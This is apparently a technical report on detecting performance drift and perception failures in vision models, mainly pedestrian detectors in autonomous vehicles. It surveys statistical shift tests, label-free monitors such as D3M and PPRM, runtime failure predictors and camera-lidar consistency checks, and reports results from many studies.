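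The output still needs interpretation. In one run, the subgroup the researchers had blurred ranked 17th, and many of the subgroups above it were smaller groups within it. On the road, a failure in low sun might appear as a failure on "westbound, evening, dry road, few parked cars", and an engineer would have to work out which of those conditions mattered.

Separate measurement has shown the same advantage in other fields. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of monitoring the quality of language-model answers, a pooled monitor missed a severe local drift in 68% of runs at one labelling budget, while separate monitors with the same total budget missed it in 12%. The choice of slices also matters. In *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026), detectors assigned to clusters of similar data outperformed the same kind of detectors assigned to random partitions.

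For road scenarios, DriftInspector's most serious limitation is its minimum support, the smallest share of the data a subgroup can make up and still be monitored. In the main experiments this minimum was 1%, which would exclude the 0.1% scenario. Engineers could lower it, but the number of subgroups then grows very quickly. The software also monitors only subgroups that were well represented in training, so it would miss a coverage gap.

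Slice monitoring also needs many labels. If a company labels 20 random cases at each step, a slice that covers 1% of the data receives one label every five steps on average. In *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025) instead assign some of the 20 labels to inputs near earlier large errors and the rest to regions of the input space that haven't been checked for a while. In an example run, the drift began at step 30, and by step 38 the labels were concentrated around it. But that test used mathematical functions with two to eight inputs, and the researchers could request a label at any point they liked, whereas a fleet operator can't label a rare case, such as a pedestrian crossing in glare, until it occurs.

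### The cost of many simultaneous tests

The census table contained 192,099 subgroups that each covered at least 1% of the data, and the photographs contained 26,597. If DriftInspector applied an ordinary 5% test to each census subgroup, it would raise about 9,600 false alarms at every comparison where nothing had changed.

This is why its threshold is as high as 5, a value its developers chose by experiment. If t roughly follows a normal distribution, that threshold cuts the expected number of false alarms from 9,600 to about 0.1, but it also makes real changes harder to detect. For the scenario whose failure rate doubled, from 8 misses in 800 encounters to 16 in 800, t is only about 1.6. For t to reach 5 on average, each window would need about 7,400 encounters with the scenario.

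Testing repeatedly causes a similar problem. The 800-encounter calculation assumes that engineers test once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If they test every morning and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm climbs well above 5%. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends replacing the usual p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. In that case, the chance of a value of 20 or more is at most 5%. With a suitable running version, this limit holds no matter when the engineers check.

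When engineers monitor many slices for a long time, even defining an acceptable error rate is difficult. They might want to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no alarm with a finite average time to its first false alarm can limit this rate in the worst case. If no slice ever changes, the alarm will still go off eventually, and if an engineer stops monitoring at that moment, every reported change will be false. Making the average time to a false alarm ten times longer delays this outcome but does not prevent it.

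Their remedy is to let the permitted error grow with monitoring time, in a measure they call error over patience:

error over patience = worst case of (error rate when monitoring stops ÷ expected monitoring time)

A company that accepts a 10% false discovery rate over an expected 1,000 time steps would set the limit at 0.0001 per step. Each slice has a running score that grows with the evidence of change. The company reports a change when a slice's score reaches 10,000 if it monitors one slice, or 10 million if it monitors 1,000. With 1,000 slices, the threshold drops to 1 million if ten slices show strong evidence together.

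However, the number of encounters needed grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. By a standard approximation, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% would take about 2,400 encounters with one slice and about 4,100 per slice with a thousand. Testing a thousand slices therefore less than doubles the wait, whereas pooling them multiplied it by more than 700. The allowance for time matters because, as the survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes, some stricter guarantees require a threshold that keeps rising, so a change late in a system's life can take very long to detect.

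Another approach is to run a single test of whether a model's performance has fallen by more than a chosen amount in any subgroup above a chosen size. SHIFT, a method introduced in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025), does this by using half of the data to find a subgroup where performance seems to have fallen and the other half to test that subgroup. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, it detected 94% of harmful changes in the inputs and 56% of harmful changes in how inputs relate to answers. The better of two existing tests detected 46% and 26%.

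Tests have so far shown that SHIFT works on large subgroups, mostly in tabular data. The smallest subgroup in those simulations was 5% of the population, and the group it flagged in a hospital example made up 42% of patients. SHIFT is a good way to find a minority whose poor results are hidden by an average, but a scenario that makes up 0.1% of exposure is far smaller than any subgroup in the tests.

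### Slices that nobody thought to define

All of this assumes that each image is labelled with its attributes. A vehicle's logs record the time, place and speed, but not whether a pedestrian was blurred or wore bright clothes. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to tag the missing attributes, then checks 60 tags per attribute by hand. Among pedestrians from BDD100K, 71% of those CLIP tagged as blurry were blurry, and CLIP found only 42% of the blurry ones.

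Wrong tags dilute a slice just as pooling does. If a detector misses 20% of blurry pedestrians and 1% of the others, a "blurry" slice that is 71% pure shows a miss rate of about 14.5%. The dilution was much worse in a test on celebrity portraits, where an image classifier failed to recognise a person in 69% of the pictures of women in hats, but the figure was only 38% when measured with CLIP's tags. Gannamaneni and colleagues use the hand-checked sample to estimate how often the tags are wrong and correct for it, which brought the figure up to 61%. Their method still searches only the dimensions on its list, so it won't find a weakness in low sun if nobody lists sun angle.

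Algorithms can also look for changed images without any tags, but they need many changed images to succeed. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, built a subtle test in which photographs of a fish facing one direction were replaced by photographs of the same species facing the other. They had to use 500 images, of which 98 (about a fifth) were affected, because with fewer no method did better than chance. They attribute the weakness of earlier methods to a trade-off between finding good groups and testing them. Data used to find the groups can't be used to test them, and splitting the remaining data among many groups leaves each test with little power.

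Using a language model to propose the slices is more promising. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate conditions under which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and adds others drawn from descriptions of the images. A second model scores how well each object fits each condition, and the method keeps a condition only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. It produced 102 slices, of which 74% matched a weakness that human experts had identified, and together they covered 90% of the experts' list. An earlier method that combined tags produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched, and covered 71% of the list. Having fewer slices also reduces the number of simultaneous tests.

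The 90% covers only weaknesses on a list that three researchers wrote. The benchmark replaced the detectors' output with the correct answers everywhere else, which left no other failures to find, so the figure doesn't measure the share of unforeseen failures that the method would find. Even a plausible suggestion can't be checked without enough data. One of the proposed conditions was cars that trees hide almost completely, but the images contained too few of them to tell whether the detectors really failed there.

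## Can an operator detect falling performance without labelled data?

An alarm that counts a detector's errors needs labelled data. The company in the sunny city has many new images but almost no labels for them. It can still test whether the images or the detector's outputs have changed, and look for indirect signs that the detector has become less accurate. Detecting a change is much easier than showing that it has reduced accuracy, and many changes don't reduce it.

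### Why labels arrive late or never

When a model misses a pedestrian, it produces no bounding box to check, so unless the vehicle brakes hard or someone complains, the operator will find the miss only if a person reviews the recording. Suppose each of 100 vehicles has 200 relevant encounters a day. At one minute per encounter, labelling them all would take more than 330 hours for each day of driving.

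Some medical labels don't exist when the model makes its prediction. Nobody can score a prediction that a patient will die within 14 days until those days have passed, and a cancer missed at screening may not be found until the next appointment. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate clinical AI, recommends monitoring substitutes in the meantime, such as predicted risks, confidence scores and input statistics, and periodically revalidating the model on newly collected patient data.

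### Three tests for a change in the data

A two-sample test compares a batch of old images with an equal number of new ones. It computes a number that tends to grow as the two groups differ more, and raises an alarm if that number is higher than chance alone would usually produce. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) compares three such tests. It uses whole batches because a familiar kind of image can become more common without any single image looking unusual. Runtime monitors, by contrast, judge each frame as the vehicle drives.

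The simplest of the three, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, needs only the model's outputs. For each class c, let F_X,c(s) be the share of old images whose score for that class is at most s, and F_Y,c(s) the same share for new images. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

t_c = max over s of |F_X,c(s) − F_Y,c(s)|

If 30% of the old pedestrian scores are at most 0.6 and 42% of the new ones are, the gap at that point is 0.12. A standard formula converts the largest gap at any score, together with the sample size, into a p-value. With C classes, the test raises an alarm if any class's p-value is at most 0.05/C, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5% or less.

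Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the images themselves. It uses a kernel, k(a, b), which scores how similar two images are. If nothing has changed, an old image should resemble the new images as much as it resembles other old ones. The statistic measures any departure from this:

MMD² = average over pairs i ≠ j of [k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ)]

Similarity between raw pixels is a poor guide, so Koch and colleagues used a learned kernel. A neural network f reduces each image to 128 numbers, and the kernel combines similarity in those numbers with similarity in the pixels:

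k(a, b) = [(1 − δ) g₁(f(a), f(b)) + δ] g₂(a, b)

Both g₁ and g₂ are Gaussian functions, which fall towards zero as their two inputs move apart, and δ limits how much the learned part matters. Training adjusts the network to maximise MMD² on one portion of the images, and the test uses the rest.

In the classifier test, an ordinary network learns to tell old images from new ones. It needs to know only when each image was taken, not what is in it. Its output h is high for images that look old and low for images that look new. The statistic, computed on images kept out of training, is the difference between the averages:

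t = (1/m) Σ h(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ h(yᵢ)

If nothing has changed, the network has nothing to learn and t stays near zero.

For the learned kernel and the classifier, a permutation test sets the threshold. The software pools the held-out images, then repeatedly reassigns the "old" and "new" tags at random and recomputes the statistic. It raises an alarm if the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. The shuffling has to keep related images together. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) shuffled whole mammography exams of four images each, because treating the four as independent would raise the false alarm rate. A fleet operator would need to shuffle whole drives for the same reason.

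### Results on retinal and tissue images

Koch and colleagues ran the tests on a set of 130,576 retinal photographs, with a model that grades diabetic eye disease. They compared an old sample drawn from all patients with a new sample drawn from a single subgroup. The model's accuracy was 86.8% overall, 84.5% on images of only adequate quality and 84.3% on patients who also had other eye diseases, so a shift towards either group would lower accuracy somewhat. The table gives the share of 100 repetitions in which each test raised an alarm, by the number of test images in each sample.

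| New sample contains only | Test | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate-quality images | Classifier | 16% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| | Learned kernel | 9% | 14% | 22% | 94% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | Classifier | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Learned kernel | 12% | 38% | 80% | 100% |
| Women | Classifier | 7% | 58% | 78% | 100% |
| | Learned kernel | 5% | 4% | 6% | 18% |

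The output test detected the quality shift in only 24% of runs with 100 images, and it failed to detect the shift to women. It did much better with other eye diseases, which probably change the model's grades. The learned kernel had to use smaller images because of memory limits, but the classifier still outperformed it when both used the same small images.

Another experiment used tissue images from five hospitals, across which a tumour detector's accuracy ranged from 75.9% to 92.6%. When the new sample came from just one hospital, the classifier detected the change very reliably, and the learned kernel did well once the sample had about 50 images. The output test was weaker, and its results depended heavily on the hospital.

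The sample sizes in the table exclude the tens of thousands of images used to train the classifier. A later version of the retinal study, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024), tested how the number of training images affects detection. With only 1,000 training images from each period, the classifier detected the quality shift in 81% of runs at 100 test images. It detected the shift to women in 4% of runs even at 500 test images, about the rate expected from false alarms alone. With 30,000 training images, it detected the shift to women in 79% of runs. Waiting for a large sample of new images would take up much of the time that an early alarm is supposed to save.

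### Matching the test to the shift

Using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images, Roschewitz and colleagues found that the output test's weakness was partly due to the kind of shift. When a disease became more or less common, the output test performed best, and tests on image features detected fewer than half of the shifts on average. When the mix of scanners changed, the output test detected 25% of shifts with 250 mammography exams, while feature tests detected at least 80% if the network that produced the features had been trained.

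The best features came from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, so they don't concentrate on one disease. With 1,000 images, running an output test and a feature test together detected nearly every shift more than 80% of the time.

They then used the two tests to work out what had changed. Their software estimates the new frequency of the disease from the model's outputs, resamples the old images to match, and tests again. If the difference in features disappears, the software attributes the shift to prevalence. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. With 1,000 images, the software correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones. It can still go wrong because a new scanner may move the model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence.

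Detection rates don't transfer easily from one application to another. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that larger batches generally made shifts in aerial and satellite images easier to detect, but how much they helped varied substantially with the method, model and dataset. An operator would have to use its own recordings to measure a test's power.

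### Harmful and harmless shifts

A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error rate. Autumn leaves change almost every picture of a tree-lined street, and a classifier would soon learn to distinguish October images from July ones, but a pedestrian detector may work just as well in both months. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a shift may not reduce performance and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes input shift as an "unsigned" measure because it measures the size of a change but not whether the change matters.

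*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) shows that drift alarms can be a poor guide to falling performance, although its models process radio signals rather than images. A drift detector set to raise false alarms 5% of the time under normal conditions flagged 59% of the data windows in an unfamiliar but harmless condition, where the model's error hardly changed. It also missed a loss of accuracy caused by movement. A monitor that tracked the model's error flagged 82% of harmful windows and 9% of harmless ones.

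An operator can test whether a shift is harmful by recreating it in old labelled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this separately for changes in the population and for faults in the data pipeline, because either can cause the same visible shift. In its experiments with simulated faults, separating the two generally gave better estimates of current performance. For a road camera, an engineer would recreate a new mix of streets separately from a dirty lens. The method depends on how well the engineer can reproduce the change, and the old data may include too few low-sun images to work with.

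Other methods estimate the harm directly from unlabelled data. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) summarises two of them. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to estimate the first model's errors. Prinster and colleagues use a test that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when a change is too severe or the correct answers have changed.

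### D3M: disagreement as a sign of error

Many different models can fit the same training data. They tend to agree on familiar inputs, where the training data constrain them, and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this into an alarm called D3M, which works in three stages:

1. **Train.** For each input, the network's last layer produces a probability distribution over the class scores instead of a single set of scores. The average gives the model's normal answer, ȳ. Each random draw gives an alternative answer, ŷ, as a slightly different model might.
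2. **Calibrate.** The software takes m old inputs that it kept out of training and draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers. It records the highest share of inputs on which any set differs from the normal answers, then repeats the process to collect 1,000 such maxima.
3. **Monitor.** The software computes the same maximum for m new inputs. For a 10% false-alarm rate, it raises an alarm if the result reaches the top 10% of the calibration values.

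For the k-th set of alternative answers, the disagreement rate is the share of inputs with a different answer, and the statistic φ is the largest of these rates:

φ = max over k of (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

Calibration and monitoring need no labels, and the operator doesn't have to keep the training data.

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised two-class version, which searches all the models that fit the old data well instead of drawing some at random. Its false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen level by at most an amount that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. With enough new inputs, it also detects a harmful shift with high probability if the maximum disagreement is higher on the new data than on the old. If it isn't, the chance of detection stays at roughly the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the operator collects. A more accurate original model makes this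 failure less likely.

The proof also assumes no concept shift. When the city opens its red bus lanes to all traffic, every alternative model can give the same outdated answer, so D3M cannot detect the change.

The researchers tested D3M on hospital records of heart disease, on everyday photographs and on tissue images from a new hospital. The photographs came from CIFAR-10.1, a set collected to resemble the well-known CIFAR-10 collection, on which many models nevertheless do slightly worse. All three shifts were harmful, so a higher detection rate is better. These are the rates with 50 new inputs:

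| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier test | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Learned-kernel test | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Output test | 46% | 12% | 87% |

With 200 inputs, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifts in each of the three datasets. With 50 inputs, Detectron matched or beat D3M on two of them, but it requires keeping the training data and retraining models during monitoring. The classifier that did very well on retinal images was nearly useless on CIFAR-10.1, probably because the change was subtle and it was trained on few images.

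D3M also raised few alarms, compared with the other methods, during at least one harmless shift. Using records from seven hospitals, the researchers trained a model to predict deaths within 14 days and tested it on later patients, half a year at a time. The model's performance barely fell.

An operator should expect somewhat worse results than these. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful shifts, but an operator has no examples of the next harmful shift to tune it on. The researchers also repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10%, and reported only those. An operator can check false alarms in the same way on old data.

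### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

A few true labels remove much of the guesswork. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label most of the new data, then use a small hand-labelled sample to correct that model's bias. They call the method PPRM. At each time step, it estimates the deployed model's risk, or average loss, as

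R̂ = ηA + B − ηC

A is the average loss on the unlabelled inputs, measured against synthetic labels. B is the average loss on the hand-labelled inputs, measured against the true labels, and C is the loss on those same inputs measured against synthetic labels. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model.

Suppose the pedestrian detector's miss rate on the unlabelled images is 3% when measured against the second model's labels. On the hand-labelled images, it is 2% against the second model's labels and 5% against the true labels. With η = 1, the corrected estimate is 3% + 5% − 2% = 6%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, but a poor model makes it noisier. PPRM therefore sets η from past data and lowers it when the second model's labels aren't much help.

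The software averages these estimates over all steps since monitoring began. It computes a lower confidence bound for that running average, Lₜ, and an upper bound for the original risk, U₀. It raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit set in advance, no matter how often the software checks. This guarantee requires no assumption about the quality of the synthetic labels. It does need some true labels, and the labelled and unlabelled inputs must be random samples of the same data. A company that labels only recordings with hard braking would break that condition.

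In the main image experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true risk crossed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. PPRM therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth, from about 200 steps to about 160. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would delay the alarms from both PPRM and the labels-only monitor.

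The running average goes back to the first step, so a long record of good performance also delays the alarm. If a detector works well for a year and its miss rate then jumps, the average will have risen by only half as much after another year. An operator could restart the monitor regularly, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Two-sample tests don't depend on assumptions about how the model fails, so they also raise alarms for harmless changes in the input, such as autumn leaves. Label-free performance tests can avoid these false alarms because they depend on the assumption that errors show up in the outputs, for example as disagreement or low confidence. They therefore miss errors that the model makes confidently.

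Glare could easily produce this kind of error. If it washes out a pedestrian completely, the image looks like an empty crossing, and alternative models are unlikely to disagree about it. The proof for D3M avoids this problem by assuming that one of the models D3M can compare is perfectly correct. The practical version has a much narrower choice of models because they differ only in the last layer. If the earlier layers have already lost the pedestrian, no last layer can recover them. Entirely separate models may not help either. In the NIST road test, all five detectors missed the same stop sign.

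PPRM can reveal confident mistakes because a person supplies some of the labels. If the second model misses the same washed-out pedestrians as the detector, its synthetic labels won't show the error, and only the true labels will reveal it. The person may need earlier frames or lidar data to tell that someone was on the crossing.

### A slice of 1% or less

None of the tests by Koch and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues involved a harmful change confined to 1% of the data. Koch and colleagues usually filled the whole new sample with one subgroup. In a milder test, they made low-quality images five times as likely to enter the sample. If "low-quality" meant the adequate-quality images, which made up about 40% of the data, their share rose to about 77%. The smallest share tested for D3M was 20%, in a test that mixed patients over 85 into a much younger group. The PPRM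 image experiments added noise to the whole stream.

All of these methods would probably struggle to detect a change in a rare scenario. Suppose that low-sun images rise from none of the data to 1%, and nothing else changes. The gap in the output test then can't exceed 0.01, even if the new images receive scores that no other image has. With m images from each period and one class, the 5% alarm threshold is about 1.36√(2/m), which falls to 0.01 only when m reaches about 37,000. If the share were 0.1%, m would have to reach about 3.7 million. MMD² scales with the square of the share, so at 1% it would be 10,000 times smaller than if every image had changed in the same way. At the same share, 1,000 new images used to train a classifier would include only about ten low-sun images.

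D3M's theory gives a similarly discouraging answer. The number of inputs it needs grows in proportion to

1 / (ξ − 2e)²

where e is the model's original error rate and ξ measures how much worse the disagreement has become. A change in 1% of the data can't push ξ above 0.01, so the formula promises nothing unless the original error rate is below 0.5%. The pedestrian detector, with a miss rate of about 1.1%, wouldn't qualify. D3M might still detect the change, but in a batch of 200 images the slice would supply only two.

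PPRM monitors overall risk, so a failure confined to a rare slice would be diluted. The operator would have to set ε below one percentage point to detect even a total failure in the slice. With one random label per step, the slice would also receive too few true labels to correct the synthetic ones reliably.

Testing the low-sun slice separately would again avoid the dilution, and software can pick it out from the time, place and direction of travel. But hand labelling would then take little work, because by the usual sample-size formula about 30 labelled encounters are enough to detect a rise in the miss rate in glare from 20% to 40%. Label-free tests would save far more work before anyone suspects that low sun is a problem, but they would then have to run on all the data, where the slice is hardest to detect.

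## Can a vehicle recognise that its own perception is failing?

Batch tests need many images, but a vehicle whose detector misses a pedestrian may have only a second or two to react. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist suggested that a vehicle could constantly check itself with such tests, but their method compared whole datasets and was too slow for real-time use. A runtime monitor instead judges each frame, or a short sequence of frames, while the vehicle drives.

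A vehicle can have very little time to recognise that its perception is failing. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector ran at ten frames a second, the 14 misses would take 1.4 seconds.

A monitor in a vehicle on the road has no correct answer to check the model's output against, so it has to compare the frame with the training data, one of the model's outputs with another, one sensor with another, or the image with a minimum standard of quality.

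### Comparing the frame with the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how much an image differs from the training images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple OOD monitor for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four falls in the tail of the training values, such as the outermost 1%.

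Other OOD scores use the detector's internal features, the intermediate numbers its network computes. One common score is the distance from a new image's features to those of its fifth-nearest training image.

Such scores react to unfamiliar images whether or not the detector can handle them. When Dario and colleagues added mild random noise to the runway images, their monitor rejected almost all of them. It caught every error, but the detector made errors on only 32% of the images and was right about nearly all the rest. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) explains that a monitor that examines only the input is independent of the model, so it is poor at predicting that model's particular failures.

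OOD scores also miss failures on familiar images. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether such scores could predict when the detector YOLOv8 would miss a person in ordinary photographs. It measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen frame where the detector failed gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen frame where it succeeded. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

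Three out-of-distribution (OOD) scores reached only 0.53 to 0.54, while a monitor trained on examples of YOLOv8's failures reached 0.93. Zimmermann and colleagues note that a model can fail on a familiar kind of image that contains nothing new.

For the same reason, a per-frame novelty score cannot reveal that a familiar scenario has become more common, as glare did after the move to the sunny city. The score depends only on the frame and the fixed training data, so the same low-sun image gets the same score in both cities. A monitor strict enough to flag glare also flagged it in the old city, only less often. Counting alarms over several weeks could reveal the increase, but that amounts to a batch test.

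### Comparing the model with itself

An uncertainty score measures how much a model's answer varies when something irrelevant to the scene changes. One way to calculate it is to run an ensemble of separately trained models on the same frame. Another is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one model several times with a different random part of the network switched off each time. If the boxes or confidence scores vary widely, the vehicle can discard the detection or slow down. But like the disagreement alarm D3M, uncertainty scores give no warning if every model or run misses the same pedestrian.

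A vehicle can also check whether its detections are consistent over time. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, predict each detected object's next position from its estimated speed, then compare the prediction with the next set of detections. An object fails the test if it vanishes from the middle of the road or if its label changes from car to bicycle. The test can't catch a pedestrian whom the detector has missed since the first frame, because there is no earlier detection to compare.

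A monitor can also learn which internal features tend to accompany a miss. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) does this for a lidar detector on nuScenes. It labels a frame as failed if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the vehicle. TRIM summarises each group of internal features by its mean, spread, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network then estimates the probability of failure from the summaries of four frames, which cover 1.5 seconds.

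Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance, at 0.436, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and so have a higher top score.

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) trains a similar monitor for camera detectors. The monitor combines features from four layers of the network and learns a weight for each. The table shows results for both monitors.

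| Monitor | Test data | AUROC | Failed frames with no alarm | Sound frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM, less sensitive setting | Lidar, nuScenes | 0.70 | 50% | 24% |
| TRIM, more sensitive setting | Lidar, nuScenes | 0.70 | 10% | 64% |
| LFA with the DETR detector | Camera, KITTI | 0.91 | 21% | Not given |
| LFA with the Faster R-CNN detector | Camera, BDD100K | 0.72 | 3% | Not given |

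At nuScenes' labelling rate of two frames a second, TRIM would raise about 24 false alarms a minute on its less sensitive setting and about 65 on its more sensitive one. LFA's 3% miss rate doesn't show how often it raises false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every frame would miss nothing. The other published scores imply that about 31% of LFA's alarms in that test were false.

The monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues trained on YOLOv8's failures has the best published figures of the three. It compares the detector's internal features with those that DINO, a general-purpose vision network, extracts from the same image. Training brings the two sets of features close together when the detector has found everyone in the image and pushes them apart when it has missed someone.

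Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of good images. YOLOv8 missed 35.7% of people across all the ordinary photographs, but 15.5% in those the monitor accepted. The monitor helped much less on pictures taken in rain, snow or fog, where the same threshold reduced the miss rate from 33.9% to 28.6%. It also needs a second large network to run alongside the detector, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet studied the delay this adds.

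### Why a pooled AUROC can mislead

A monitor can achieve a high AUROC by detecting difficult situations, even if it cannot identify the frames within them on which the model fails. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 1,000 frames of straight driving and on 100 of 200 frames of turning. A monitor that gives every turning frame the same high score and every straight frame the same low score has an AUROC of 0.87 overall, but 0.5 within each group, which is no better than chance.

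Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found this effect in VAD, a model that plans a vehicle's path from camera images. They tested a latent-space monitor, which uses the model's internal features. In one test, they counted a plan as failed if its final heading differed by more than 10 degrees from the human driver's. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.910, but a monitor that received only the driving command, such as "turn left", reached 0.795.

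On strongly curved paths, where these failures were most common, every monitor was near chance. The high overall scores therefore came largely from distinguishing turns from straight driving. This effect was weaker for other kinds of failure. When a plan counted as failed if it was more than a metre too far to one side, the best monitor scored about 0.70 on strongly curved paths, down from 0.909 overall.

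The audit also tested whether a monitor needs internal features. For the heading failures, a monitor that used the vehicle's motion, the command and the planned path reached 0.922. Adding internal features raised this to 0.925, a difference that could be due to chance. For LaneSegNet, a model that maps lanes from camera images, a monitor that used only the predicted lanes reached 0.825, compared with 0.780 for one that used only internal features. An outside evaluator without access to a company's network might therefore be able to build a competitive monitor. The study covered only two models and tested the plans on recorded drives, where they could not affect what happened next.

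In the audit, novelty scores were nearly useless for VAD, at 0.50 to 0.53, but reached 0.73 for LaneSegNet. Whether unfamiliar features indicate an error evidently depends on the model and the task.

Missed-object monitors may have the same weakness. A crowded frame offers more chances to miss someone, so a monitor could gain part of its AUROC by recognising crowds. In the sunny city, a monitor might correctly score glare frames as riskier than shaded ones, yet be unable to identify which glare frames contain a missed pedestrian. It could trigger slowing in low sun, but it couldn't alert the vehicle to a person on the crossing. To check for this, the company would need to calculate AUROC on the low-sun frames alone.

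### Comparing one sensor with another

Lidar supplies its own light, so it may detect a person whom low sun has washed out of the camera image. Comparing sensors is therefore more promising for the running example than any check of the camera model alone.

Antonante and colleagues' monitor compares the outputs of camera, lidar, radar and the software that fuses them. It runs three tests on each pair of outputs, within the area that both cover. The first checks whether both report the same number of objects. The second matches the objects and checks whether any two matched objects are at least 2.5 metres apart, and the third checks whether their classes match. The six pairs give 18 results, which the monitor updates every 0.3 seconds.

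A single failed test shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. One method therefore looks for the smallest set of faults that could explain all the results. If lidar and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, the simplest explanation is a camera fault. In realistic scenarios in a driving simulator, the monitors gave enough warning to stop the vehicle before a crash. However, the tests still pass if every sensor misses the same object, and the method wrongly identifies the camera as faulty if lidar and radar both miss a person the camera detects.

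When a vehicle has only two sensors and they disagree, a majority vote cannot settle which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests using earlier frames and the vehicle's own motion to predict what each sensor should report. The sensor that differs more from its prediction is more likely to be the one at fault.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the outputs of camera and lidar models on a real car, a Volkswagen ID.3. The software calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It compares the class, distance and dimensions of objects only inside that zone, so a disagreement about a distant parked car does not trigger a stop. A separate anomaly monitor checks the camera image for unfamiliar content, using networks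 such as autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct ordinary images and tend to do badly on unusual ones. When this monitor raises an alarm, the system saves the sensor data for retraining.

The researchers tested the system in two staged scenes in a parking lot. In the first, they stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera model classified it as a truck and the lidar model did not recognise a vehicle, so the car made an emergency stop. In the second, a person lay in the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture, stopped the car and saved a recording of the scene. After the researchers retrained the model on that recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

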